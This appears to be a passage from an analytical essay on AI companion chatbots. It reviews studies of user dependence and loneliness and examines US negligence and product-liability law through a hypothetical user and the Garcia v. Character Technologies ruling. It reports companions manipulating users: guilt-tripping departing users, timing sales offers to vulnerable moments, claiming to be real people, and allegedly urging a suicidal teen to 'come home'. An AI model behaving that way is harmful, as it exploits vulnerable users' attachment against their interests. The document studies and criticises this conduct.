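Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships to get them to act in the product's interests instead of their own. The study had only 16 volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, so it shows that these things happen but not how often. It also can't show that anyone planned for the arguments to end at a paywall.

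Users also have ordinary reasons to stay. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a companion paper, participants said that the chatbot was always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening friends. Constant availability is much of what people are paying for, so it would be odd to call it a trick.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, offer a way of separating the harmful features from the rest. They draw a map that runs from causes, such as commercial incentives or training that rewards engagement, to traits of the companion, and from those traits to harms such as reduced autonomy. They analyze four traits in detail:

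- the relationship has no natural end
- the company may discontinue the product
- the companion acts as if it fears abandonment
- the companion makes users feel protective of it

They briefly discuss fourteen others. They illustrate the lack of an ending by quoting a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk. A better design might borrow from Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up and left home instead of dying.

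Knox and colleagues define a companion as harming a user if she is worse off than she would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By this demanding standard, Ana's chatbot might improve her life overall and still harm her, if a better design would have spared her the sales offer on a bad evening. But they present the links in their map as hypotheses, and the goodbye experiments test only a small part of the map.

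### Whether use helps or harms

Short studies tend to find benefits. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes earlier research by De Freitas and other colleagues in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, mainly because participants felt heard.

Trials lasting several weeks have found less evidence that companion chatbots affect users. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could miss a small effect. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more.

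Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial also found no lasting benefit. The warm versions briefly improved people's mood, but after a month neither emotional nor social health differed between users of warm and cold versions. People who had discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the researchers suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct damage.

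In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less.

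The four-week study of ChatGPT use doesn't establish that heavy use causes loneliness, although many people cite it as evidence of this. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those whose month was going badly may have chosen to talk more. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, which helps but can't rule out this possibility. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did socializing. The study had no group that used no chatbot, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

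The trials' results on intimate conversation also differ. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people assigned personal topics than among those who could talk about anything. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by almost 9 points compared with political ones. The comparison groups and the questions differed, so both results could be correct, but it is too early to say that confiding in a chatbot makes people depend on it.

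The effects probably vary with the user. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026), a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. But among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) describes a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among lonely people. It also describes other research that links intensive use and weak human support to lower well-being. None of these correlations shows which factor came first. Chen and Hiniker also cite a 2026 randomized experiment by Jiang and colleagues, *Love, Actually?*, in which AI companions drew time and energy away from human relationships for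 some groups.

Users who write online about their relationships with chatbots report benefit more often than harm. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 25 percent of the Reddit posts they studied described a clear net benefit and 3 percent a net harm, while 9.5 percent acknowledged emotional dependency. But these were the most popular posts on a supportive forum, and an AI model classified them. When the researchers repeated the classification with a second model, the two sets of results agreed only moderately.

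*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), a literature review, calls the evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness "emerging". It treats dependency as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as a causal effect across the population.

Ana has talked to her chatbot for 850 hours, far longer than anyone did in these trials. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about 5 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked for at most three and a half hours in total. Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers assign people to use a chatbot as much as Ana does, so the evidence on the heaviest users will probably remain observational.

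### OpenAI's counts of users in distress

OpenAI, which has data on far more people than any trial, estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 percent of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure comes to about 1.2 million people. The suicide figure is a share of users, though Fraser and colleagues treat it as a share of conversations.

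Neither number shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. To measure its effect on suicidal thoughts, one would need to compare

P(suicidal thoughts | uses ChatGPT) − P(suicidal thoughts | the same people without it).

OpenAI's figure roughly estimates the first term, but only for people who put suicidal thoughts into words. It doesn't measure the second. The count doesn't show that ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts, just as crisis line volunteers' daily conversations with suicidal people don't show that the volunteers cause them. It doesn't show that ChatGPT helps, either, though some of those users may have felt better afterward. The attachment figure also depends on where OpenAI draws the line between normal and heightened attachment.

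OpenAI has also published evidence that it can change how its chatbot behaves. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score on a test of emotional reliance, where higher is better, rises from 0.507 for the model's August 15 version to 0.976 for its October 3 version. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. Even so, the company could measure how its model handles dependence and change it substantially between versions seven weeks apart. A later OpenAI post describes summaries that help ChatGPT detect risks that only become clear over time. For now, this work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

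### Which premises hold, and for whom

The ethical argument's first premise, that the user depends on the companion, is well supported for a minority of adults.

The second premise was that the provider invites, controls and profits from that dependence. Control is the best-supported part, since both OpenAI and the British researchers changed a model's social behavior and measured the result. How much providers invite dependence varies by product, even among companion apps. In the audit, Flourish never pressed a departing user to stay, while PolyBuzz did so more than half the time. Companies obviously profit from subscriptions and longer use, but there is less evidence that particular manipulative replies bring in money.

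Whether dependence leaves users worse off is contested. For healthy adults who chat for a few minutes a day, the average effect over a month seems to be close to zero. For heavy users and lonely users, the evidence is mainly correlational, and the results are mixed. The trials described here enrolled adults, so they can't establish how companions affect teenagers, the focus of much of the public concern.

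However, the argument doesn't depend on companions being harmful on average. A product can help most of its users and still require care when someone could get badly hurt. Average loneliness scores are relevant to whether Ana should cut down, but they are little help in deciding how the chatbot should respond on the night she says she wants to die. They also don't determine whether it should sell her a lifetime plan on a bad evening, and none of these experiments tested a sales offer from a companion to someone already attached to it.

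## When negligence law requires protecting another person

Suppose Ana attempts suicide on the night she says she wants to die, and is badly hurt. If she sued the provider for negligence, an American court would first ask whether the provider had helped put her in danger or had only failed to help her out of it.

### Creating a risk and failing to rescue

Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, give the example of a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid a collision, but a bystander who sees it coming has no duty to act. Likewise, an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope has no duty to rescue a drowning stranger.

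Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. Under section 37, anyone whose conduct hasn't created the risk has no duty unless an exception applies. Restatements are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They don't bind judges, and Delaware's highest court has declined to adopt this one, but many courts rely on them.

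In the California Supreme Court's *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), Justice Kruger gave three reasons why the law generally doesn't require bystanders to help. People should be free to decide whether to help strangers, courts would struggle to set a standard of unselfishness, and it would be hard to make a workable rule for cases where fifty people could have helped and none did. These reasons carry less weight when the bystander is a company that charges the person in danger $20 a month and she has told only its chatbot about the danger.

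The distinction depends on whether the defendant created a risk, not simply on whether they acted. A driver who fails to brake has done nothing at that moment, but driving the car created the danger. According to the court in *Brown*, judges should therefore consider the defendant's entire conduct. For Ana's provider, that conduct includes the 14 months before her message as well as the reply to it.

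The content of the reply still matters a great deal:

- An *encouraging* reply tells Ana that she has suffered enough and that death would be a relief. This makes her position worse, so the ordinary duty of care applies and her lawyers don't need an exception.
- A *bland* reply says that it is sorry and asks about her day. The provider can argue that it was only a bystander, because Ana was widowed and perhaps desperate before she subscribed.
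- A *helpful* reply gives her a crisis number and urges her to call it. Her remaining complaint is that the provider didn't alert anyone, which looks most like a failure to rescue.

Plaintiffs have a reason to present the provider as an active cause of the harm. In *When AI causes harm* (2026), Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, of a California injury firm, describe AI platforms as "active participants" in conversations that preceded deaths. In *Garcia*, a case involving a suicide, a federal judge in Florida let a negligence claim against Character.AI proceed.

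If the chatbot gave Ana a bland reply, her lawyers might argue that it had gradually replaced the friends who would have noticed how bad things were. Section 39 of the Restatement would help them, because it requires someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk to take care to reduce it, even if that conduct wasn't careless. For example, a driver whose car stalls in the road must protect oncoming traffic even if the breakdown wasn't the driver's fault. But the lawyers would need evidence that Ana had withdrawn from other people because of the chatbot. The month-long trials don't provide it, since they found little average effect on users' social lives.

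Abraham and Kendrick think the whole distinction is confused. Courts call a landlord's duty to provide adequate security against robbers an exceptional "affirmative" duty, although it involves anticipating danger and taking precautions, just as driving does. Stapleton (2009) also questioned how clearly and consistently the Restatement uses the language of risk. The bland reply is hard to classify because it is both something the provider's software did and a failure to help. Courts still draw the distinction, so Ana's lawyers would want an exception to fall back on.

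### Special relationships

A special relationship obliges one party to protect another from harm that the first party did not create. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties under the Third Restatement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2011) lists the recognized examples. Section 40 of the Restatement covers transport companies and their passengers, innkeepers and guests, businesses and the people who enter their premises, schools and students, landlords and tenants, and custodians and those in their custody. It also covers employers' duties to employees who are in imminent danger or injured and helpless. Section 41 covers duties to control one person for the safety of others, such as a parent's duty to control a child. The list in section 40 is open-ended, and its drafters suggest family members as a likely addition.

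Companion providers aren't on the list. The closest entry is probably the business open to the public. If Ana collapsed in a shop, the shopkeeper would owe her reasonable care after knowing her for five minutes. A company whose chatbot has talked to her for 850 hours might owe her less. That seems odd, but courts developed the category for land and buildings, where the owner controls the place in which the customer is in trouble, and Ana is in her own home.

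The California Supreme Court's *The Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018) explains what recognized special relationships have in common. Damon Thompson, a student at UCLA, complained for months that other students were insulting him. University staff knew that he was hearing voices, and a university psychiatrist had urged him to enter a hospital. In October 2009, Thompson stabbed a fellow student, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory. Rosen survived and sued. The university argued that colleges have no duty to protect adult students from crime, but the court held that they do during classes and other activities tied to the curriculum. The California Court of Appeal later let the case continue against all the university defendants except a psychologist in *Regents of the Univ. of Cal. v. Superior Court* (2018).

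The Supreme Court identified four common features: one party depends on the other for protection, the other has greater control over the means of protection, the duty extends only to a limited group, and the relationship often particularly benefits the party that owes the duty.

Ana depends on her chatbot for company. The court's example of dependence was a bus passenger, who is shut in a moving vehicle and needs the driver to summon help or open the doors. Ana can call a doctor herself. But students can also leave a classroom, and the court still counted their reliance on colleges for "structure" and "guidance" as well as safety. A court could apply this reasoning to someone who turns to her chatbot whenever things are bad, though that would be a significant extension.

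The provider has considerable control over its chatbot's conversations with Ana but hardly any over the rest of her life. It decides how the chatbot can respond to talk of suicide, whether a crisis number appears and whether a human can take over. It doesn't know what is in her medicine cabinet, and it can't stop her from closing the app. *Regents* faced a similar problem and limited the college's duty to activities the college had some control over, excluding students' unrelated social lives. On that model, Ana's provider would be responsible for how its chatbot responds but not for everything she does afterward.

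A companion app's subscribers are a limited group, much like a college's enrolled students. Such a group is harder to identify among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Knowing that a particular user is in danger doesn't solve this problem, since California courts have held that police have no special relationship with a resident merely because officers know of a threat to that person. A court could limit the duty to people who use a general assistant as a companion, but it would then have to decide when someone who had used the assistant for homework had begun using it as a companion.

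Benefit to the provider fits best of the four. Shops and hotels couldn't operate without customers, and Ana's provider earns money from her attachment for as long as she keeps paying.

The history of the college cases also helps answer the objection that Ana is an adult. Until the 1960s, colleges stood in the place of parents. As students gained more freedom, courts came to treat colleges as bystanders, partly because a duty to prevent drunken assaults would have required colleges to police students' private lives. The court in *Regents* drew on a 1983 Massachusetts decision that refused to treat these roles as the only two options. A college that no longer supervises its students' morals may still have to protect their physical safety, especially since colleges have encouraged people to expect that protection. Replika has encouraged a comparable expectation by advertising a companion "who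 cares".

### Policy after the relationship

*Brown* set out a two-step test for a duty to protect. Three athletes whose taekwondo coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's national governing body, and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. They argued that policy considerations could create a duty to protect even without a special relationship. The California Supreme Court disagreed. A plaintiff must first show a special relationship or another recognized basis for the duty. Courts then consider the policy factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), which can limit or remove the duty but can't create it. Ana's lawyers therefore couldn't win just by showing that a duty would be good policy.

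The case also suggests how a court might treat a company that only supplies the underlying model. The lower court found that USA Taekwondo had a special relationship with the coach because it registered and disciplined coaches. It found that the Olympic Committee could regulate USA Taekwondo but had no special relationship with the coach or the athletes. The Supreme Court expressed no view on these findings. If other courts follow the lower court's reasoning, a firm that licenses a model to Ana's provider and has no dealings with her is less likely to owe her protection.

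The *Rowland* factors include how foreseeable the harm is, how closely it is connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. Judges apply them to a whole category of cases. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users a week reveal suicidal thoughts to its chatbot, which largely settles whether harm to such users is foreseeable.

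The burden depends on what reasonable care would involve. A good automated reply costs very little per message, and OpenAI has reported large improvements in its model's replies. Human review would cost much more. If each of those 1.2 million people needed ten minutes of an employee's time, the company would need 200,000 hours of work a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers. Under Learned Hand's test, which weighs a precaution's burden against the expected harm, requiring a helpful reply would be easy to justify. Requiring human review of every message might not be, although the case is stronger for the few users who seem to be in immediate danger.

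### Offers and promises of help

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help or promising to. Section 42 of the Restatement covers these voluntary undertakings. As Abraham and Kendrick summarize it, a person who takes on a service that others need for their safety must use reasonable care if carelessness would leave those others worse off than no service at all, or if someone relies on the service. For example, a school that chooses to provide crossing guards may be liable if it then fails to send them.

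This exception suits companion chatbots in one respect, because it depends on what the provider offered and what Ana relied on. If her chatbot had promised to help whenever she felt desperate, and she had therefore stopped calling a friend at those times, she would have a reasonable argument. The provider might reply that a generated sentence isn't a corporate promise, but this is unconvincing if the provider designed the persona to offer such reassurance. A public claim by the provider that its system detects suicidal users and directs them to help would be even stronger evidence.

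But an undertaking covers only the help someone undertook to give. In a 1983 case discussed in *Brown*, the court held that helping an injured motorist didn't oblige highway patrol officers to collect evidence for her lawsuit. Similarly, a provider that undertakes to reply supportively hasn't necessarily undertaken to call an ambulance. The rule also favors companies that promise nothing, which is awkward if we want companies to build better safeguards and tell users about them.

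### Therapists and pastors

The California Supreme Court has twice considered what a confidant must do after learning that someone may die. *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) concerned Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley. He told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months after telling his psychologist about the plan.

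The therapists argued that they owed Tarasoff no duty because she wasn't their patient, but the court held that their relationship with Poddar was enough to create one. When a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim or calling the police.

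In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled against the parents of Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old who had discussed his problems with pastors at a large Protestant church in Los Angeles County. After he survived an overdose in March 1979, he told two of them that he was sorry he hadn't succeeded. They assumed the hospital staff already knew about his state of mind and told no one. He shot himself less than three weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

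The court refused to impose that duty on counselors who aren't therapists. It had previously required people to prevent suicide only in special relationships, such as the one between a hospital and a patient in its care, and foreseeing a suicide wasn't enough to create such a relationship. The majority also worried that suicidal people would avoid counselors for fear of ending up in a psychiatric ward.

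| | *Tarasoff* | *Nally* | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidant | Hospital therapists | Pastors | A companion chatbot run by a company |
| Person in danger | Someone the patient threatened | The person confiding | The person confiding |
| Basis of the contact | Outpatient treatment | Unpaid religious counseling | A paid subscription |
| Physical custody | None | None | None |

Ana's case looks more like *Nally*, since she is a danger only to herself and her chatbot isn't a therapist. Even if the chatbot were a therapist, *Tarasoff* wouldn't necessarily require the provider to tell anyone, because a California appeals court declined in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) to extend the duty to warn to cases where patients might harm themselves. *Tarasoff* is more relevant when a user threatens someone else, as in the suit over the Florida State University shooting.

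But several of the reasons for protecting the pastors from liability don't apply to the provider. The majority didn't want to discourage "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial" help, and it thought courts couldn't easily set standards for counselors of many different faiths. Ana's provider is a business with no religious mission. The majority also didn't decide whether counselors who present themselves as professionals could be liable, so a provider that advertises mental health support is in a weaker position than one that advertises a friend.

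Justice Kaufman's separate opinion in *Nally* fits Ana's case better than either ruling. Kaufman thought the pastors did have a duty, because they had invited a close counseling relationship, claimed to be able to treat severe depression and knew suicide was possible. The duty was only to recognize the limits of their competence and advise Nally to seek medical care. They had done that, so Kaufman agreed that they should win. If Ana's provider had the same duty, the bland reply would probably breach it and the helpful one would meet it. Only one other justice joined the opinion, so it isn't the law in California.

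A therapist has to show the skill that members of the profession ordinarily have, but companion providers don't belong to a profession, so they have no equivalent standard. Justice Mosk objected in *Tarasoff* that even psychiatrists had no reliable standard for predicting violence, and he would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted it. Courts might eventually base a standard for chatbots on published tests of how models respond to people in crisis. Until then, experts for each side would probably disagree about what a competent companion should have done.

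### Suicide and the chain of causation

Even if Ana's lawyers proved that she was owed a duty and that the reply was careless, they would still have to prove that the reply caused her injury. If she had died, her family would have to prove causation in a wrongful death suit. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, an event that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They reasoned that a person who takes her own life does so by deliberate choice, and that this choice is the legal cause of her death. Judges were also reluctant to blame anyone else for a suicide because suicide was historically viewed as a crime.

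There are several exceptions. Hospitals can be liable when they fail to protect patients they know to be suicidal, as California's highest court held in two cases from the 1960s about patients who died in psychiatric wards. A hospital's precautions for these patients are meant to prevent suicide, so it would make little sense for a suicide to excuse the hospital's failure to take them. Some courts also hold a defendant responsible for a suicide if the defendant caused a mental state in which the person couldn't understand what she was doing or resist the impulse to do it.

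Intentional wrongdoing is another exception. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow alleged that the defendant's deliberate threats and accusations had been a substantial factor in her husband's suicide. A California appeals court allowed her claim and rejected superseding cause as a defense to intentional wrongs.

None of these exceptions fits Ana's case neatly. The provider doesn't have custody of her, she was grieving before she subscribed, and the provider presumably didn't want her to hurt herself. But the reasoning in the hospital cases could apply outside hospitals. If a court held that providers must respond carefully to suicidal messages, suicide would be the risk that made a careless response wrong. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress can also rest on recklessness, so a provider that knew its chatbot encouraged suicidal users and left it unchanged would face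 a greater risk of liability.

Ana's lawyers would also need to show that a better reply would probably have made a difference. The majority in *Nally* called the connection between the pastors' conduct and the death "tenuous at best", because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally after his overdose and his parents had rejected advice to hospitalize him. If Ana had told nobody else, the chatbot's reply might have mattered more, but her lawyers would still find it very difficult to prove what she would have done after a different reply.

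California courts test causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims in several pending chatbot death suits to depend on causation. Kaufman was right to insist on keeping causation separate from duty. If Ana fails to prove causation, she loses her own case, but a ruling that providers have no duty would also defeat users with much better evidence.

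### Limits, privacy and false alarms

Defense lawyers worry about how far such duties would extend. Schwartz and Appel warn that parts of the Restatement, including its open list of relationships, could make it harder for people to know in advance what they may be liable for. After the *Regents* decision, the Federalist Society's *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018) criticized California for again moving ahead of other states in expanding liability. But Ana's claim rests on both her attachment and the provider's control over her conversations, and the duty would be to take reasonable care, not to guarantee her safety.

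The threat to privacy is harder to dismiss. A provider can't respond to signs of danger unless it looks for them, and people tell companions things they tell nobody else. California courts had a similar concern when they refused to make colleges prevent alcohol-related crimes in dormitories. Chatbot providers can partly avoid this problem because their software already has to process Ana's message to reply, and checking it for suicidal intent needn't show it to anyone new. The provider intrudes more if it keeps a record that she is suicidal, lets employees read her conversations or contacts someone outside. A person who expects that may stop confiding, which is why the court in *Bellah* feared that forcing psychiatrists to reveal suicidal intentions could inhibit treatment.

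Outside alerts would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a system checks 800 million users in a week, 1.2 million of whom express suicidal intent. If it catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so roughly seven out of eight alerts will be wrong. These error rates are invented, but any system that looks for something rare in a very large population has this problem.

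The majority in *Tarasoff* considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for saving potential victims. That reasoning is less persuasive for Ana, because Tarasoff didn't know she was in danger and couldn't protect herself, whereas a mistaken alert meant to help Ana could bring the police to her door. Laws that require professionals to report suspected child abuse involve a similar trade-off, but a competent adult has a stronger claim than a child to decide who hears about her troubles. It therefore makes sense to reserve outside alerts for immediate danger. A false alarm within the conversation usually means only that the user reads a crisis number she didn't need.

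Finally, liability might lead providers to withdraw support from the people who need it most. A provider can most easily avoid a bad reply by showing a standard warning and ending the conversation, or by closing the accounts of users who mention suicide. The majority in *Nally* similarly feared that a duty to refer would stifle free counseling, and California's legislature has protected some volunteer rescuers from ordinary negligence claims to encourage them to help. Companies that sell companionship have a commercial reason to keep users talking, but one large verdict could outweigh it.

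Courts could discourage providers from abruptly cutting users off by treating that as careless in itself. A provider that has encouraged Ana to confide in its chatbot for 14 months may leave her worse off by ending her access than if it had never offered it. Such a rule wouldn't help people whom providers turn away at sign-up. Kaufman's limited duty gives providers less reason to turn anyone away, because they can meet it without ending the conversation, by urging the user to get medical help.

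## What the lawsuits claim and what courts have decided

Justice Kaufman would have based a duty on the close relationship that the pastors had invited. The judge in the best-known American ruling on a companion provider also saw grounds for a duty of care, but did not base it on a relationship. The ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months.

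### The Garcia ruling, claim by claim

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether to dismiss the case at an early stage. In making that decision, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a legal wrong. Her order of May 21, 2025 therefore contains no findings about what happened to Sewell or why.

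Garcia alleged that Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the character and couldn't go a day without it. The character asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In his last exchange with the character, he promised to come home to it, and it asked him to come as soon as possible.

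Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and its two founders. She also sued Google, which had employed the founders and supplied computing services. Conway let almost all the claims continue.

| Claim | Ruling | Judge's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | Continues, for design only | The app's design can be a product, but the ideas expressed in it can't |
| Negligence | Continues | The company released an app that created a foreseeable risk it could control |
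| Negligence through breach of a criminal statute | Continues | Neither side had properly argued whether the sexual chats broke a Florida law protecting children |
| Failure to warn | Continues | Garcia says she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Continues | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
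| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct wasn't outrageous enough, and none of it was aimed at Garcia herself |
| Unjust enrichment | Continues | Access to the app may not have been adequate payment for Sewell's data |

In the one dismissal, Conway wrote that outrageous conduct typically requires offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's interactions took place through his devices. If other Florida judges apply that requirement strictly, a companion chatbot, which can't touch anyone, could say almost anything to a user without its conduct counting as outrageous.

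Ana would struggle to make the deception claim because she has always known that her character isn't real. Conway accepted the claim because Sewell allegedly thought the characters were real.

### Where the duty came from

Character Technologies argued that it owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him. Garcia's lawyers replied that it did have a special relationship with him and had also created a foreseeable risk of harm.

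The first reply didn't persuade Conway. In Florida, someone who otherwise has no duty to prevent a person's suicide can acquire one by taking custody and control of that person, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell. They relied on its control over the app, but Conway noted that they cited no authority for that argument. Ana's lawyers would have the same problem in Florida, though they could argue for a duty more easily under California's test.

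Garcia's second reply succeeded. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a case about an underground power cable, a duty arises when an activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant is in a position to control that risk. Garcia alleged that the companies knew of the danger. Google employees had warned years earlier that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words, because people are used to language coming from someone accountable for it. Conway held that the company took on a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions against it when it released the app to the public.

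The duty arose from releasing a risky product. On this reasoning, the company would owe the same duty to a boy who opened the app once and formed no attachment to any character. Sewell's attachment still mattered because it was part of the danger the company had allegedly foreseen. Similarly, a power company owes a duty because it runs the cable, and the risk of electrocution determines what precautions it must take.

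This reasoning helps Ana with a claim for physical injury, because she wouldn't have to prove that 850 hours of conversation had created a special tie. But it gives little support to more demanding duties, such as loyalty or keeping the chatbot's personality stable. It is also one trial judge's reading of Florida law, which doesn't bind other judges. Conway didn't decide whether the company had been careless or whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

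### Product or service

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, while a company that provides a service is usually liable only if it was careless. The standard legal examples of products are objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts have generally refused to treat words or ideas as products, and one federal appeals court took that view of *Dungeons & Dragons*.

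Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product liability claims over Character.AI's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged design defects were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content. A Florida court had made a similar distinction when it treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit alleging that the app had distracted a driver. Conway accepted that conversations may have been what ultimately harmed Sewell, but she reasoned that the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

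Eric Goldman, a law professor who studies the internet, calls this distinction nonsensical in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Goldman argues that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does, and that the design is itself a form of expression. Goldman would limit product liability to physical goods.

The British trial of warmer and colder models offers a partial answer, because the researchers changed users' attachment without writing any of the chatbot's sentences. A setting like that seems more like the strength of a drug than an idea. But a jury would have to look at what the chatbot told people to decide that the setting was too high. The distinction between design and speech is much easier to apply to age checks, or to the timing of a sales offer, than to a companion's statement that it would miss Ana.

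Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). That weakens Goldman's objection for companions that role-play sex, though it may still apply to those that only offer sympathy.

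The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero argues for applying product liability to AI companions. This approach is attractive partly because it requires neither a special relationship nor a theory of what a chatbot is. It also puts the cost of injuries on the company that can test and change the design, and a family doesn't have to prove what the company's engineers should have known.

Product liability's main weakness for this subject is that it mostly covers physical injury and property damage. It would be relevant if Ana hurt herself after a bad reply, but it probably wouldn't compensate her if she regretted buying a lifetime plan or no longer recognized her companion.

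OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service, but that label carries its own legal risks. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law without a license. *Built to Blame*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says the insurer treats OpenAI as a service provider with professional responsibilities. Calling a companion chatbot a service raises the question of how much skill it should show, and the standard could be quite demanding if the chatbot plays a therapist.

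Conway's reasoning also extends to firms that supply the underlying model. She let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, based on the allegation that Google had contributed technology and taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. It wouldn't have been enough for the app to use technology that Google had made public. Goldman worries that firms offering models for others to build on could become strictly liable for the resulting products, and would then stop sharing their models. Google's involvement was unusually close, though, so an ordinary supplier has a good argument that the ruling doesn't apply to it. Either way, a supplier can't use its distance from the user as a defense, as it could under the law of special relationships.

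### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Character Technologies' broadest defense was the First Amendment. Its motion compared Garcia's suit to failed suits over music, movies, television and video games, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides hosted by George Mason University. The company said it was defending its users' right to receive the characters' messages.

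Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. Businesses can sometimes do this for their customers, as a beer seller did when it challenged an Oklahoma law that barred sales to young men but not to young women. But the company also had to show that the characters' output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that at such an early stage. She reasoned that speech expresses something and that the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model do. She drew on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether a company that leaves a decision to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice of its own.

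Goldman thinks that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real question is who the speaker is. Barrett wrote only for herself, so her remarks aren't binding law. Goldman also regrets that Conway didn't discuss *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. That court thought "addictive" might just mean "engaging" when applied to a game. The British trial gives a reason to doubt this for companion chatbots, because it found that people can want a chatbot more while liking it less.

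Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's output will count as speech of some kind. People read it for ideas and comfort, much as they read other text. But that wouldn't decide the case, because the law already penalizes fraud and false advertising, and a therapist can commit malpractice using only words.

The amount of valuable conversation a rule would suppress matters more. Ana has a real interest in receiving her chatbot's affection, and a provider that feared lawsuits over affection might remove it. A rule against selling her a lifetime plan while she is having a bad evening would barely affect that interest.

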